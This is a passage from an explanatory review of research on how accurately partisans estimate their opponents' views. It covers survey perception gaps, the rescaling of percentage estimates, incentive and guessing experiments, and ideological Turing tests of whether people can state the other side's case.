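Before the election, the average error did not differ significantly from zero, partly because a few very warm guesses can balance many that are slightly too cold. When the true rating is 18, a guess can be at most 18 points too cold, but a guess of 50 is 32 points too warm. The guesses also appear accurate partly because the two parties did dislike each other intensely, so pessimistic guesses were close to the truth.

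Lees and colleagues had loosely expected guesses to improve after the election, but the errors grew. This was mostly because actual ratings rose by about 3 points on average, while people's guesses fell by only about 1. Americans had warmed slightly toward their opponents but had not noticed that their opponents had warmed toward them too. Trump never conceded, so the result may not hold for other elections.

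### Which party and which people are further off

The surveys disagree about which side understands the other less.

| Survey | What people estimated | Who was further off |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkin and colleagues | Share of opponents with mainstream views | Republicans (27 points against 19), on different statements |
| Graham and colleagues | Liberals' and conservatives' moral concerns | Liberals |
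| Pasek and colleagues | How much opponents value democratic principles | Republicans, by about 10 points in the first survey and 5 in the second |
| Lees and colleagues | How warmly opponents rate one's own party | Democrats, after controls |

Yudkin and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the parties, because the choice of statements affects each party's score. A different list could reverse the order. Lees and colleagues found that Republicans were more accurate than Democrats with the same ideology, but that more conservative people were less accurate than more liberal ones. Since most Republicans are conservative, the two findings partly offset each other, and the table's last row doesn't mean that the average Republican guessed much better than the average Democrat. The surveys give no good reason to think that either party is generally worse at predicting the other's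 beliefs.

Studies more consistently find that people with strong political commitments are less accurate. Yudkin and colleagues, Pasek and colleagues, and Lees and colleagues all found this, and in Graham and colleagues' sample extreme liberals exaggerated most and moderate conservatives least. The relationship is often weak, however. In Yudkin and colleagues' survey, the correlation between how partisan people's own views were and the size of their gap was .10 for Democrats and .24 for Republicans, so most of the variation in the gap had other sources.

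The findings on friends and social media conflict. Democrats in Yudkin and colleagues' survey who had politically mixed friendships were more accurate about Republicans' opinions, but people in the 2020 panel with more friends and relatives in the other party were slightly less accurate about that party's hostility toward their own. Someone with many Republican friends may learn what Republicans want without learning how they feel about Democrats. Panel members who often posted about politics were no less accurate than those who seldom did, and those who trusted political information on social media were more accurate.

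Lees and colleagues also report that accuracy improved among people who posted more after the election than before it. This finding is uncertain because the estimate fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .064).

### Competing explanations

People may be applying a stereotype of each party. This would explain why moderates, who have less reason to think badly of either side, also exaggerated the differences between the sides in Graham and colleagues' study, and why liberals and conservatives exaggerated the views of their own side. Mistaken beliefs about who belongs to each party may contribute to the stereotype. But a stereotype that everyone shares does not explain why strong partisans err more than others.

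People may also judge a party's voters by its leaders and its loudest members. In Pasek and colleagues' first survey, Democrats expected Republican members of Congress to rate the democratic principles at 46 and Democratic members to rate them at 84. Republicans expected 42 from Democratic members and 82 from their own. These estimates are close to those for ordinary voters, as they would be if people infer the views of one group from the other, though a single bad impression of the party could produce both. Yudkin and colleagues add that the most politically active people, whom opponents hear from most, are also the least typical. If this is the cause, people may be reasoning well from a biased sample, and correcting the error would require a better one.

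Dislike is a third possible cause. In Yudkin and colleagues' survey, people who thought worse of their opponents' character had larger gaps (a correlation of .19 for Democrats and .36 for Republicans). In the 2020 panel, coldness toward the other party predicted error better than any other attitude measured. Dislike can't be the whole cause, since people also misjudge their own side, and Lees and Cikara's participants expected harsh judgments from fellow party members.

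*Through the ideology of the beholder* reports that citizens' policy views are strongly associated with how they see supporters of both parties. Policy views may affect these perceptions separately from party loyalty. A person on the far left may see most Republicans as extreme because their positions are far from her own, even if she feels no hostility toward them.

A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations, because they predict many of the same answers. A Democrat who dislikes Republicans and thinks they are extreme may hold either view because of the other, or both because of the news she watches. The same problem affects the findings on education and news. Partisan news may distort its audience's view of opponents, and people who already have a distorted view may seek out partisan news.

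In the 2020 panel, which surveyed the same people in August and November, those who warmed toward the other party also became more accurate about how its supporters saw them. Stable traits such as personality can't explain this, because each person is compared with themselves. But the panel does not show which change came first, and some event between the surveys could have caused both. To test whether one causes the other, researchers would have to change people's beliefs about their opponents and see whether their feelings change, or change their feelings and see whether their beliefs change.

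## Experiments on the survey questions: are the errors real?

Researchers who survey party supporters treat the number a person gives as the number that person believes, but the two may differ. Someone who is unsure of a percentage may give an answer closer to the middle (rescaling). Someone who dislikes the other party may deliberately exaggerate its extremism (expressive responding). Others may have no belief and guess because the survey requires a number. Researchers may also have chosen items on which they expected people to go wrong. If these reasons explain most of the perception gap, party supporters understand their opponents much better than the surveys suggest.

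### How rescaling works

Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017) argue in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* that people can misstate the size of a group without being misinformed about it. Their example is a question about what share of Americans are of Cambodian descent. Someone who has met very few would think of a figure below 1%. But this person also knows that a handful of acquaintances is a poor sample and that most groups are much larger, so a sensible answer is somewhat higher than the first impression. The true share is about 0.07%, so even someone whose impression was exactly right would answer too high. By the same reasoning, people should give answers that are too low for very large groups.

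Landy and colleagues turn this into a formula, using evidence that people think about proportions as odds. The odds of a view are the share who hold it divided by the share who don't, so 80% has odds of 4 and 20% has odds of 0.25. Taking the logarithm puts 80% and 20% equally far from 50%, whose log-odds are zero. On this scale, the step from 50% to 20% is about as long as the step from 20% to 6%. The formula is

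log-odds of the answer = *w* × log-odds of the truth + (1 − *w*) × log-odds of the prior.

The prior is the share a person would expect without knowing anything about the group, and *w* is the weight on the truth, between 0 and 1. The formula assumes that the person's impression of the group is accurate, so any error comes from the weight on the prior.

With equal weights (*w* = 0.5) and a prior of 50%, the log-odds of the answer are half those of the truth, so the odds of the answer are the square root of the true odds. If the true share is 6%, the odds are 6/94, or 0.064. The square root is 0.253, and 0.253/1.253 gives an answer of 20%. People would report a true 2% as 12.5% and a true 80% as 67%. The table shows how much the result depends on the weight and the prior.

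| True share | Answer with prior 50%, *w* = 0.5 | Answer with prior 50%, *w* = 0.25 | Answer with prior 25%, *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.5% | 27% | 8% |
| 6% | 20% | 33% | 13% |
| 30% | 40% | 45% | 27% |
| 60% | 55% | 53% | 41% |
| 80% | 67% | 59% | 54% |

When the prior is 50%, people's estimates always fall on the same side of half as the truth. If the true share and the prior have equal weight, people will mistake a majority for a minority whenever the two add up to less than 100%. With a prior of 25%, for example, they will estimate a 60% majority at 41%.

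Landy and colleagues give a reason to expect a prior near 50%. A pollster who can ask what share of people are Asian American can also ask what share are not, and the two shares always average 50%. They add that people may hear more about minorities than about majorities, which would lower the prior.

### Guesses about the size of groups

Landy and colleagues tested the formula on two large surveys. In a 2014 poll by Ipsos MORI, 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated what share of their compatriots were, for example, immigrants, Christians or unemployed. On 95 of 98 items, the average guess was too high if the group was small and too low if it was large. The guesses were typically 17 percentage points from the truth, but only 6 from the formula's predictions. In a European survey, 38,339 people in 20 countries estimated the foreign-born share of the population, and their guesses were typically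 9 points from the truth and 5 from the formula's predictions.

Many errors also changed direction when guesses were compared with the formula's predictions instead of the true figures. People in every country in the Ipsos poll overestimated the immigrant share of their population, sometimes by a factor of eight, but in most countries their guesses were lower than the formula predicts for a group of that size. Fear of immigrants or alarming news coverage would have pushed the guesses higher, so neither seems necessary to explain why people overestimate immigration.

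However, Landy and colleagues chose the weight and the prior that best fitted these same answers. The good fit shows that the errors follow a smooth curve, but it doesn't show that people's impressions are accurate, because people with only a vague sense of which groups are large and which are small would produce much the same curve.

Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, extended the test to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. Rescaling explained much of the systematic error, far better than biases toward particular groups did. People made the same errors about groups with no political meaning, such as Americans who hold a valid passport or own a washing machine. This is good evidence that much of the error has nothing to do with politics or fear of particular groups.

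The best-known figures on political parties come from Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*. In March 2015 they asked 1,000 Americans what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to each of four groups that people associate with that party. The last two columns of the table apply the rescaling formula with a prior of 50%.

| Group | True share | Average guess | Formula, *w* = 0.5 | Formula, *w* = 0.25 |
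|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are Black | 24% | 42% | 36% | 43% |
| Democrats in a union | 11% | 39% | 26% | 37% |
| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 9% | 29% | 24% | 36% |
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6% | 32% | 21% | 34% |
| Republicans who are Southern | 36% | 40% | 43% | 46% |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 34% | 42% | 42% | 46% |
| Republicans aged 65 or over | 21% | 39% | 34% | 42% |
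| Republicans earning over $250,000 | 2% | 38% | 13% | 28% |

On average, the guesses are 20 points from the truth, 9 points from the formula's answers with equal weights, and 4 points from its answers with a weight of 0.25.

Two YouGov polls from 2022 help show which weight is more realistic. Americans estimated what share of all adults belonged to each of 43 groups, and put gays and lesbians at 30% (in reality 3%), bisexuals at 29% (4%) and transgender people at 21% (0.6%). With a weight of 0.25, the formula gives 30%, 31% and 22%. Ahler and Sood's respondents therefore seem to have made no special mistake about gay, lesbian and bisexual Democrats. But they guessed that 38% of Republicans were high earners, 10 points more than the same weight gives, so this error needs another explanation.

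A weight of 0.25 means that three-quarters of a person's answer comes from a general expectation about percentages, so the person has little idea how large the group is. Rescaling can show that people do not confidently believe a third of Democrats are gay, but it does not show that they know the real figure.

Ahler and Sood's choice of groups also enlarged the errors. None of the eight groups makes up more than 36% of its party, so any pull in respondents' guesses toward 50% produces an overestimate. Ahler and Sood report that respondents overestimated the groups' shares by 342% on average, but the question about high earners accounts for about 60% of that figure, because a small true share makes the relative error very large. They acknowledge that their list of groups is neither comprehensive nor systematic.

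### Errors that rescaling cannot produce

A prior well below 50%, unlike a prior of 50%, can explain why people mistook most of the majority views in Yudkin and colleagues' survey for minority ones. Such a low prior might seem natural if people assume that whatever a pollster asks about is uncommon.

But the same survey contains a test of that assumption. Only 15% of Democrats agreed that most police are bad people, and Republicans guessed 52%. Pulling 15% toward a low prior cannot produce 52%. The prior would have to be about 66% if the true figure had a weight of 0.25, and about 87% with equal weights. To fit all the answers, Republicans would need a low prior for moderate views among Democrats and a high prior for extreme ones. Those priors would amount to a belief about Democrats, which the survey set out to measure, rather than a general habit with percentages.

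The climate surveys raise a similar difficulty. Americans guessed that 43% of the public supported wind and solar power on public land, when 80% did. If people weight the truth and their prior equally, that guess implies a prior of about 12%. With that prior, they would estimate a group that is really 6% of the population at 8 or 9%, but they report about 30%. No single prior fits both kinds of question with equal weights, and putting less weight on the truth reduces the mismatch without removing it.

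Kardosh and Sklar (2026) raise a different objection in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, a letter responding to Guay and colleagues. They argue that people notice and remember rare things more readily, so a minority seems larger than it is in everyday experience, before anyone asks for a percentage. In their earlier experiments, participants saw sets of Black and White faces and judged what share were Black. When the true share was 45%, the average estimate was above 50%. Rescaling toward a prior of 50% or less cannot raise 45% to above 50%.

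Kardosh and Sklar also compared Black and White faces when each made up 25% of the set. Participants overestimated both, but overestimated the Black faces more. Rescaling could explain this only if people expected Black faces to be more common than White ones, which Kardosh and Sklar consider implausible.

Researchers have disputed this comparison. In *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority*, Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) pointed out that people also overestimate how many marbles are blue when most are red, and that the claim of an extra effect for real-world minorities rested on a single experiment. Kardosh and Sklar cite a preregistered replication in which the difference between Black and White faces appeared again.

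Guay and colleagues attribute much of the error to rescaling, and Kardosh and Sklar accept that rescaling contributes, so the two sides are closer than their exchange suggests. They disagree about the rest of the error. The experiments with faces can't show how large it is in surveys, because participants had just seen the faces they were estimating, whereas nobody has seen a country's whole population. If Kardosh and Sklar are right about attention, though, the same process could affect guesses about opinions. A few supporters with extreme views would be easy to notice and remember, so people would overestimate how common they are.

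### Payment, arithmetic and guessing

Ahler and Sood ran an experiment to test whether people meant the numbers they gave. They randomly assigned online workers to one of four versions of the questions, with 91 to 98 people in each. One group answered the ordinary questions. Another earned five cents for each answer within 5 points of the truth, which could raise their pay from 25 cents to 65. The bonus should discourage people from exaggerating to express dislike.

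A third version tested whether people misuse percentages. When researchers ask separately about several groups that cannot overlap, the answers often add up to more than 100%. Someone who says that 30% of Democrats are Black may mean 30 out of every 120 or 150. In this version, people gave a percentage of the party for every category, such as Black, White, Latino and other, and the answers had to total 100%.

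The remaining version tested whether people simply don't know how common the groups are in the country. It showed people a slider set to each group's true share of all American adults, and they moved it to their estimate for the party.

| Group | True share | Ordinary question | Paid for accuracy | Total of 100% | National share shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6% | 27% | 28% | 25% | 36% |
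| Republicans earning over $250,000 | 2% | 32% | 35% | 29% | 39% |
| Republicans who are Southern | 36% | 42% | 41% | 61% | 53% |
| Average of all eight groups | 18% | 37% | 38% | 36% | 44% |

Payment did not significantly change the average answer for any of the eight groups. Ahler and Sood had so few people in each version that they could have missed a 5-point reduction for a single group, but not a 20-point reduction. People's feelings about a group also had very little to do with how large they thought it was. Puryear and colleagues, who paid ten times as much per accurate answer in their study of moral wrongs, found no significant reduction either. Expressive responding therefore seems to explain little of the error in such answers.

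Making the answers total 100% reduced the error by only about 2 points out of 23. This version also produced some of the best evidence against rescaling. People estimated that 61% of Republicans were Southerners, when the true figure was 36%, and that 12% were non-Christian or had no religion, when the true figure was 19%. Rescaling would pull both estimates toward 50%, but the estimate for Southerners went past 50% and the estimate for non-Christians fell below the true figure. Both errors match the stereotype of a Southern, Christian party. Only 51 people answered the questions about Republicans in this version, so these figures are rough.

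Showing respondents the national shares made their estimates worse, by about 7 points on average. A follow-up study found that using a slider raises estimates by about 3 points, which explains part of this. Still, people who could see that only a few per cent of adults earn over $250,000 guessed that 39% of Republicans do.

YouGov tried another kind of help in 2025 with 3,906 Americans. Before half of them estimated the sizes of five groups, YouGov explained percentages in numbers of people, for example that 3% of adults is about the population of Washington State and that 20% is one adult in five. Average estimates fell for every kind of group. This made them more accurate for transgender people and gun owners but less accurate for pet owners and car owners, and the overall error rose. If people had just misunderstood percentages, the explanation should have helped with large groups as well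 as small ones. The examples of 3% and 20% more likely gave people a lower starting point, similar to a lower prior in the formula.

Paying people for correct answers can show whether they are hiding what they know, but it can't help people who don't know the answer. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap*, studied guessing using factual questions on which the parties differ, such as where Barack Obama was born. In an ordinary poll format, people were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the truth suited their party. When the survey offered a "don't know" option and asked people not to guess, this gap fell to about 21 points. Counting only answers that people were confident about halved the remaining gap. Shen and colleagues conclude that most of the excess gap comes from uninformed people guessing in their party's favour, and little from informed people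 giving answers they know to be false.

These questions were about facts, so the 40% doesn't apply directly to estimates of what opponents think. But the surveys of opponents' views mostly ask everyone for a number, and a similar share of those numbers may be guesses. An uninformed Democrat who thinks badly of Republicans would guess that a large share of them hold an extreme view, and neither payment nor a lesson in percentages would change the answer.

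### Probabilities about individual voters

When people give a single number, a guess looks the same as a firm mistake. Carlson and Hill (2022), in *Experimental Measurement of Misperception in Political Beliefs*, distinguished the two by asking for probabilities. Participants learned about real people who had answered the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, and estimated the chance that each had voted for a given candidate in the 2016 presidential election. They earned a small payment for accuracy on each answer.

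Under this method, people who have no idea can say 50%, which researchers can distinguish from a real mistake, such as saying 95% and being wrong. Carlson and Hill also asked participants for an answer before and after each piece of information about the voter, to see what participants learned from it.

Participants were less biased than people in earlier studies of second-order beliefs. Knowing the voter's party and which problem the voter considered most important improved their accuracy most. Participants still showed a modest egocentric bias, meaning that their own choices affected their guesses. They also showed a modest bias when the voter differed from them in some trait.

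This is encouraging, but predicting a vote is easier than predicting an opinion. Most Republicans vote for the Republican candidate, and this is widely known. The surveys that found large errors asked how common a view is within a party, which knowing a person's party doesn't tell you. Carlson and Hill also changed several things at once. They asked participants about individuals, had them answer in probabilities and paid them, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of these changes.

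### Placing twenty supporters on a scale

In *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans’ policy attitudes*, Dias, Lelkes and Pearl kept the question about opinions within a party but changed how people answered it. In five studies with 9,405 Americans, participants gave their own view on abortion, border control or gun control on an 11-point scale. Most participants then placed 20 tokens on the scale to show where 20 supporters of a party would stand, instead of naming one number for the average Democrat or Republican.

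Researchers can now distinguish errors about a group's average from errors about how much its members disagree. Suppose that ten supporters of a party are at 2 on the scale and ten are at 8. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 3. Someone who places all 20 tokens between 4 and 6, with an average of 5, gets the average right but underestimates how much the supporters disagree.

That is close to what Dias and colleagues found. In their representative sample of 2,069 people, Democrats' placements of Republicans and Republicans' placements of Democrats, averaged across the three issues, were both within a tenth of a scale point of the truth. But people underestimated how widely opinions varied within each party by more than a factor of two, and they were nearly as wrong about their own party. Democrats' estimates of the standard deviation were 1.46 points too low for Republicans and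 1.37 points too low for Democrats.

The accurate averages describe the crowd and not its members, since about as many people overestimated a party's extremity as underestimated it.

To check whether the task itself was responsible, Dias and colleagues randomly assigned people in another study either to place tokens or to name one position for each party. People who named one position put the parties about 6 points apart, and those who placed tokens put them about 5 apart. The true distance was between 3.0 and 3.7 points, so using tokens reduced the exaggeration by more than a third. The participants were a convenience sample of online workers, which may be why they exaggerated the distance while the representative sample got the averages right. The evidence that people do not exaggerate the other party's average position therefore comes mainly from the representative sample.

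People tended to place their most extreme tokens first. Dias and colleagues suggest that extreme supporters come to mind most easily, so a quick answer about "the average Republican" describes them, but people with 20 tokens to place go on to think of others. This explanation fits Kardosh and Sklar's argument about attention. It also implies that a single-number question measures a real impression, though not everything a person knows about the party.

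Paying people for accuracy did not change how much variety they saw within the parties, and neither did their skill with numbers. Payment did make their estimates of the averages less extreme in some cases, and people with the best number skills were about half a scale point closer to the true average than people with the worst. Weak number skills and partisan exaggeration may therefore explain part of the error about averages, but they do not explain why people see each party as too uniform.

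Rescaling doesn't explain it either. If people pulled their estimates of uncertain shares toward the middle, they would put too many tokens on rare positions and too few on popular ones. That would spread the tokens out, but people bunched them together. Participants could also produce a wide spread when they expected one. When Dias and colleagues asked about colour preferences among Americans and Canadians, people scattered their tokens across the scale.

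Dias and colleagues chose their three issues because they expected people to exaggerate the divisions on them, which makes the accurate averages more convincing. But three issues are too few to show how accurate people would be on other issues, such as the moral wrongs in Puryear and colleagues' study.

### How much of the perception gap is left

Rescaling should affect everyone similarly when they estimate the same number. In Ahler and Sood's survey, though, Republicans and Democrats both overestimated the groups in their own party, and overestimated those in the other party by more. Republicans' estimates for the four Democratic groups averaged 41% and Democrats' averaged 32%, when the true average was 12%. Democrats' estimates for the four Republican groups averaged 44% and Republicans' averaged 39%, when the true average was 23%.

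A defender of rescaling could reply that people know less about opponents and so pull their answers harder toward the prior. The same reply would also apply to people's guesses about moral wrongs in Puryear and colleagues' study, which averaged 13% for their own side and 23% for opponents. With a prior of 50%, the formula gives these averages if the weight on the truth is about 0.65 for one's own side and 0.4 for the other. Landy and colleagues make this point about minorities, noting that people who feel threatened by a group may give higher estimates because they are biased against it or because they are less certain of its size.

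Ahler and Sood found that, for seven of the eight groups, the people most interested in political news gave the most exaggerated estimates. Yudkin and colleagues found the same pattern for estimates of opponents' views. If uncertainty were the main cause of the errors, people who follow politics closely should be more accurate, because they know more. They probably have a clear but wrong picture of the other party, which uncertainty about numbers would not produce.

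The formula gives a rough estimate of how much rescaling could contribute to the headline result of Yudkin and colleagues' survey. The table compares people's actual guesses with what they would have reported if they had known the true shares and had a prior of 50%.

| | True share | Formula, *w* = 0.5 | Formula, *w* = 0.25 | Actual guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans with extreme views | 34% | 42% | 46% | 53% |
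| Democrats with extreme views | 29% | 39% | 44% | 56% |

Between 7 and 11 points of the Democrats' 19-point gap remain, as do between 12 and 17 points of the Republicans' 27-point gap. So about half of the reported gap is probably a mistake about the other party, and the rest may be a mistake about percentages. Payment might reduce the gap a little more, and the token experiment suggests that letting people think of more than one kind of supporter would reduce it by more than that. None of these adjustments corrects for Yudkin and colleagues' choice of statements, which is one reason some researchers ask people to state the other side's case instead of estimating how many hold it.

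## Imitation tests: can people state the other side's case?

In an imitation test, people pose as their opponents instead of estimating a number. For example, a Democrat writes or talks as a Republican would, and Republicans judge the result.

### Caplan's challenge

The economist Bryan Caplan gave the test its name in *The Ideological Turing Test*, a 2011 blog post (Bet On It). The economist Paul Krugman had told an interviewer that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't explain what liberals think. Caplan doubted this but liked the idea of checking it. In Alan Turing's test for machines, a judge converses with a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart. In an ideological Turing test, a person takes the computer's place and tries to pass as a supporter of a political view they oppose.

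Caplan, a libertarian, proposed to enter a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same with five libertarians and an audience of libertarians. Voters guessing at random would pick the impostor one time in six, so an impostor who drew about a sixth of the votes would pass. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. He argued that economics students have to learn the arguments for government intervention but can earn a doctorate without learning the libertarian ones.

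People who dislike a view are tempted to misdescribe it, because a weak version is easier to dismiss. In a later Econlib post (2013), Caplan argued that a well-designed test gives them the opposite incentive, since people who describe a view accurately are more credible when they reject it. The test also discourages expressive responding. A Democrat who caricatures Republicans in a survey usually faces no penalty, but the same caricature would not convince Republican judges that a Republican wrote it.

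### Four written tests

Most researchers have used short written texts instead of live questioning. Robyn Dawes, who later defended social projection, ran the earliest of these experiments with Singer and Lemons in 1972. Caplan's 2013 post quotes the psychologist Clark McCauley's account of it. The researchers asked students who supported the Vietnam War (hawks) and students who opposed it (doves) to write statements that the typical hawk and the typical dove on campus would endorse. A second group of hawks then agreed or disagreed with the hawk statements, and a second group of doves did the same with the dove statements.

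The judges rejected statements mostly for being too extreme. Hawks rejected 16 of the 40 hawk statements written by doves as too extreme, and 11 of the 40 written by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the 40 dove statements written by hawks as too extreme, and 8 of the 40 written by fellow doves. McCauley concludes that doves exaggerated how extreme hawks were, while hawks showed only a weak tendency to exaggerate about doves. Since hawks also rejected 11 statements by fellow hawks, belonging to the other side accounts for only about 5 of the 16 rejections of doves' statements.

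Dawes and colleagues suggested that people may disregard signs of moderation because they find them harder to take in, or may exaggerate because an extreme position is easier to reject. A commenter on Caplan's post suggested another possible explanation, that doves may have applied the word "hawk" to a different set of people from those who called themselves hawks, and described those people correctly.

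Mike Yeomans studied the debate over Obamacare, the American health care law, in *The straw man effect* (2022). Supporters and opponents described the most common arguments for and against the law, and had an incentive to do so well. Yeomans used language-processing software to find how their imitations of the other side's arguments differed from the genuine ones. People had only a limited ability to reproduce the other side's case or to tell genuine arguments from imitations. The imitations were generally less extreme than the genuine arguments, whereas the doves of 1972 had made hawks sound more extreme than they were.

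Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols reached a more optimistic conclusion in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. In 2019 they recruited 902 Democrats and Republicans online and asked each to write at least 100 words explaining why they were a Democrat or a Republican. They assigned the party at random, so about half the writers told the truth and half pretended to belong to the other party. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Another 746 Democrats and Republicans each read 16 statements, some real and some fake, from both parties, and earned up to $4 for correctly guessing which were real.

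Republican readers did no better than chance at telling real Republicans from Democrats who were pretending, and the same was true of Democratic readers judging supposed Democrats. Readers also rated the fake writers as just as strongly committed to their supposed party as the real ones.

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) studied three British disputes, over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. They recruited 600 writers, 100 from each side of each dispute. Each writer gave three arguments that someone on their own side might make and three that someone on the other side might make. Another 1,200 people rated their agreement with these arguments from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), without knowing which side the writers were on. Ten people from each side rated each argument.

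Brand and colleagues scored the imitations in two ways, using ratings from the side being imitated. An imitation passed the absolute criterion if the rater agreed or strongly agreed with it. It passed the relative criterion if its rating was at least as high as the average rating, rounded to a whole number, that the same side gave its own members' arguments.

| Writers | Side they imitated | Average rating of genuine arguments | Average rating of imitations | Passed, relative | Passed, absolute |
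|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% | 32% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% | 49% |
| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Brexit supporters | Brexit opponents | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% | 46% |
| Brexit opponents | Brexit supporters | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% | 44% |

Brand and colleagues take these results as evidence of mutual understanding, but leave open whether the pass rates are surprisingly high or low. Many genuine arguments would also fail a standard based on their own average, so a pass rate of 54% does not mean that the other 46% of imitations were poor. The two columns of ratings give a fairer comparison. Imitations scored lower than genuine arguments in all six groups, but by at most three-quarters of a point on the seven-point scale.

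### What passing shows

A convincing imitation is impressive only if the judges could have spotted a poor one. Readers were no better at judging statements from their own party, although Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols expected them to be because people should know more about their own side. This was partly because readers answered "real" too often. To use invented numbers, a reader who answers "real" to 65% of the real statements and 65% of the fake ones will be right about 65% of the real ones and 35% of the fake ones, or 50% overall if there are equal numbers of each. Readers' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

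Nichols used statistical models to check whether the fake statements differed from the real ones. Several models did no better than chance. But a lasso regression, which keeps only the features most useful for prediction, classified statements correctly about 70% of the time, and combining it with a language model improved accuracy further. The real and fake statements therefore differed in ways that readers missed.

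Much of the apparent conflict between Yeomans and the other researchers may come from whether people or software judged the imitations. People had trouble spotting imitations in Yeomans's study too, and the evidence of misrepresentation came from software. Mastroianni suggests that the results may differ because of the subjects, or because writing a whole statement differs from listing arguments. The difference in format cannot explain why Yeomans disagrees with Brand and colleagues, since both studies had people list arguments.

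People can spot an imitation by features that have nothing to do with beliefs. One reader who tried the task online reported on Experimental History that a statement seemed real because it was long and rambling and contained a very specific local anecdote. A Democrat who knows every reason Republicans give might not think to invent such an anecdote, and so could fail the test without misunderstanding Republicans.

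Short texts are also easy to fake. Another reader pointed out that anyone can write "I am a Republican", and asked how a paragraph is much different. Caplan's design included an hour of questions, which would test whether an impostor knew how real supporters answer objections. Mastroianni agrees that longer texts or live questioning might expose more pretenders, but says real supporters might also struggle to write 1,000 convincing words about their beliefs, or look suspicious under questioning.

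Raters in the British study said how far they agreed with each argument, rather than trying to spot impostors. Before raters saw the arguments, Brand and colleagues put them all into the first person and removed the sarcastic and insulting remarks that many contained. For example, one writer had called vaccine opponents idiots who think they will become magnetic, and raters saw a first-person statement of the same belief without the insult. The editing makes sense if the aim is to test whether people know the other side's reasons. But it also removed the remarks most likely to expose the writers as impostors, so the pass rates don't show how well people would do if they had to sound like their opponents unaided.

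Measuring agreement caused a further problem with veganism. Non-vegans rated arguments for veganism 4.55 on average and arguments against it 4.49, so a vegan who ignored the instructions and argued for veganism would probably have scored just as well. The relative standard for vegans posing as non-vegans was also only 4, or "neither agree nor disagree". Their 71% pass rate is therefore weak evidence that they understood non-vegans. The same rate is better evidence of understanding among non-vegans posing as vegans, who had to reach 6.

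Someone can imitate the other side perfectly and still doubt that its stated reasons are its real ones. A Brexit opponent might write that Britain should make its own laws, and still believe that most people who say so really dislike foreigners. Imitation tests measure whether people know what their opponents say, but some of the survey errors may be about opponents' motives.

### Knowing reasons and knowing numbers

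The surveys of party supporters found large errors in their estimates of how many opponents hold a view. People can make these errors and still write convincing imitations, because they need only a reason that some opponents really give, and don't need to know how many give it.

Suppose that 30 of 100 genuine Republican statements mention immigration. Democrats believe that immigration matters to twice as many Republicans as it does, so 60 of their 100 fake statements mention it. A Republican who reads one of those 60 will see nothing odd, because the reason is familiar. Even a reader who knew both numbers, and called every statement that mentioned immigration fake, would be right about only 60 fakes and 70 genuine statements, or 65% of the total. A reader who didn't know them would do worse. The Democrats could therefore pass the test easily while being badly wrong about how many Republicans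 care about immigration.

A model that has analysed hundreds of statements can detect such differences in frequency, whereas a reader has 16 statements and a general impression of the party. This may partly explain why Nichols's model outperformed people, although differences in style could also have helped it.

The two studies also gave different instructions. Brand and colleagues asked for reasons that an opponent might give, so an uncommon reason could still pass if raters agreed with it. Yeomans asked for the most common arguments, which people can't identify without some sense of how often opponents use each one. People did worse on Yeomans's task, as we would expect if they know opponents' reasons better than how common those reasons are. But the studies covered different issues in different countries, so the comparison is only suggestive.

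Mastroianni concludes that Democrats and Republicans seem to understand each other about as well as they understand themselves. Most of the writers probably knew the main reasons people give for supporting the other party, which is more than you would expect from the surveys alone. But the experiment did not test whether they knew how common each reason was, so the errors found in the surveys could still be real.

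Depending on their purpose, people may need to know the other side's arguments more than how common its views are, or the reverse. A campaigner who wants to answer an opponent's argument has to know the argument. A legislator who wants to know how many of the other party's voters would accept a compromise could learn this from a good poll without being able to explain those voters' reasons.

### Who does better

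These studies give little support to Krugman's claim that one side understands the other better. Democrats and Republicans were equally convincing in the 2019 experiment, and Brand and colleagues found no reliable difference between the sides of any dispute, except on the absolute criterion for veganism. The doves of 1972 did a little worse than the hawks, but on few statements. None of these studies tested Caplan's own claim, which was about people with doctorates.

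In the 2019 experiment, the strength of people's party loyalty made no difference to how well they wrote or judged imitations, even though strong partisans usually have larger perception gaps. Having friends and relatives in the other party, or living in a state where it dominates, made little or no difference either. Age, race, gender and education never changed performance by more than 5 percentage points. Writers' average prediction of how many readers would believe them was correct, but individual predictions did not correlate with the results.

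In Yeomans's study, more politically sophisticated people were better at stating their own side's arguments but no better at stating the other side's.

Brand and colleagues predicted that people who often researched a topic, or discussed it with people who disagreed, would pass more often. They found no evidence for this, and people who often discussed vaccines with those who disagreed did slightly worse. On the absolute criterion for veganism, people who researched or discussed the topic more were also less likely to pass. Vegans probably discuss veganism more than other people do, and this criterion was harder for them to pass because non-vegans rarely agreed strongly with any argument. This result may therefore reflect which side people were on rather than any effect of research or discussion.

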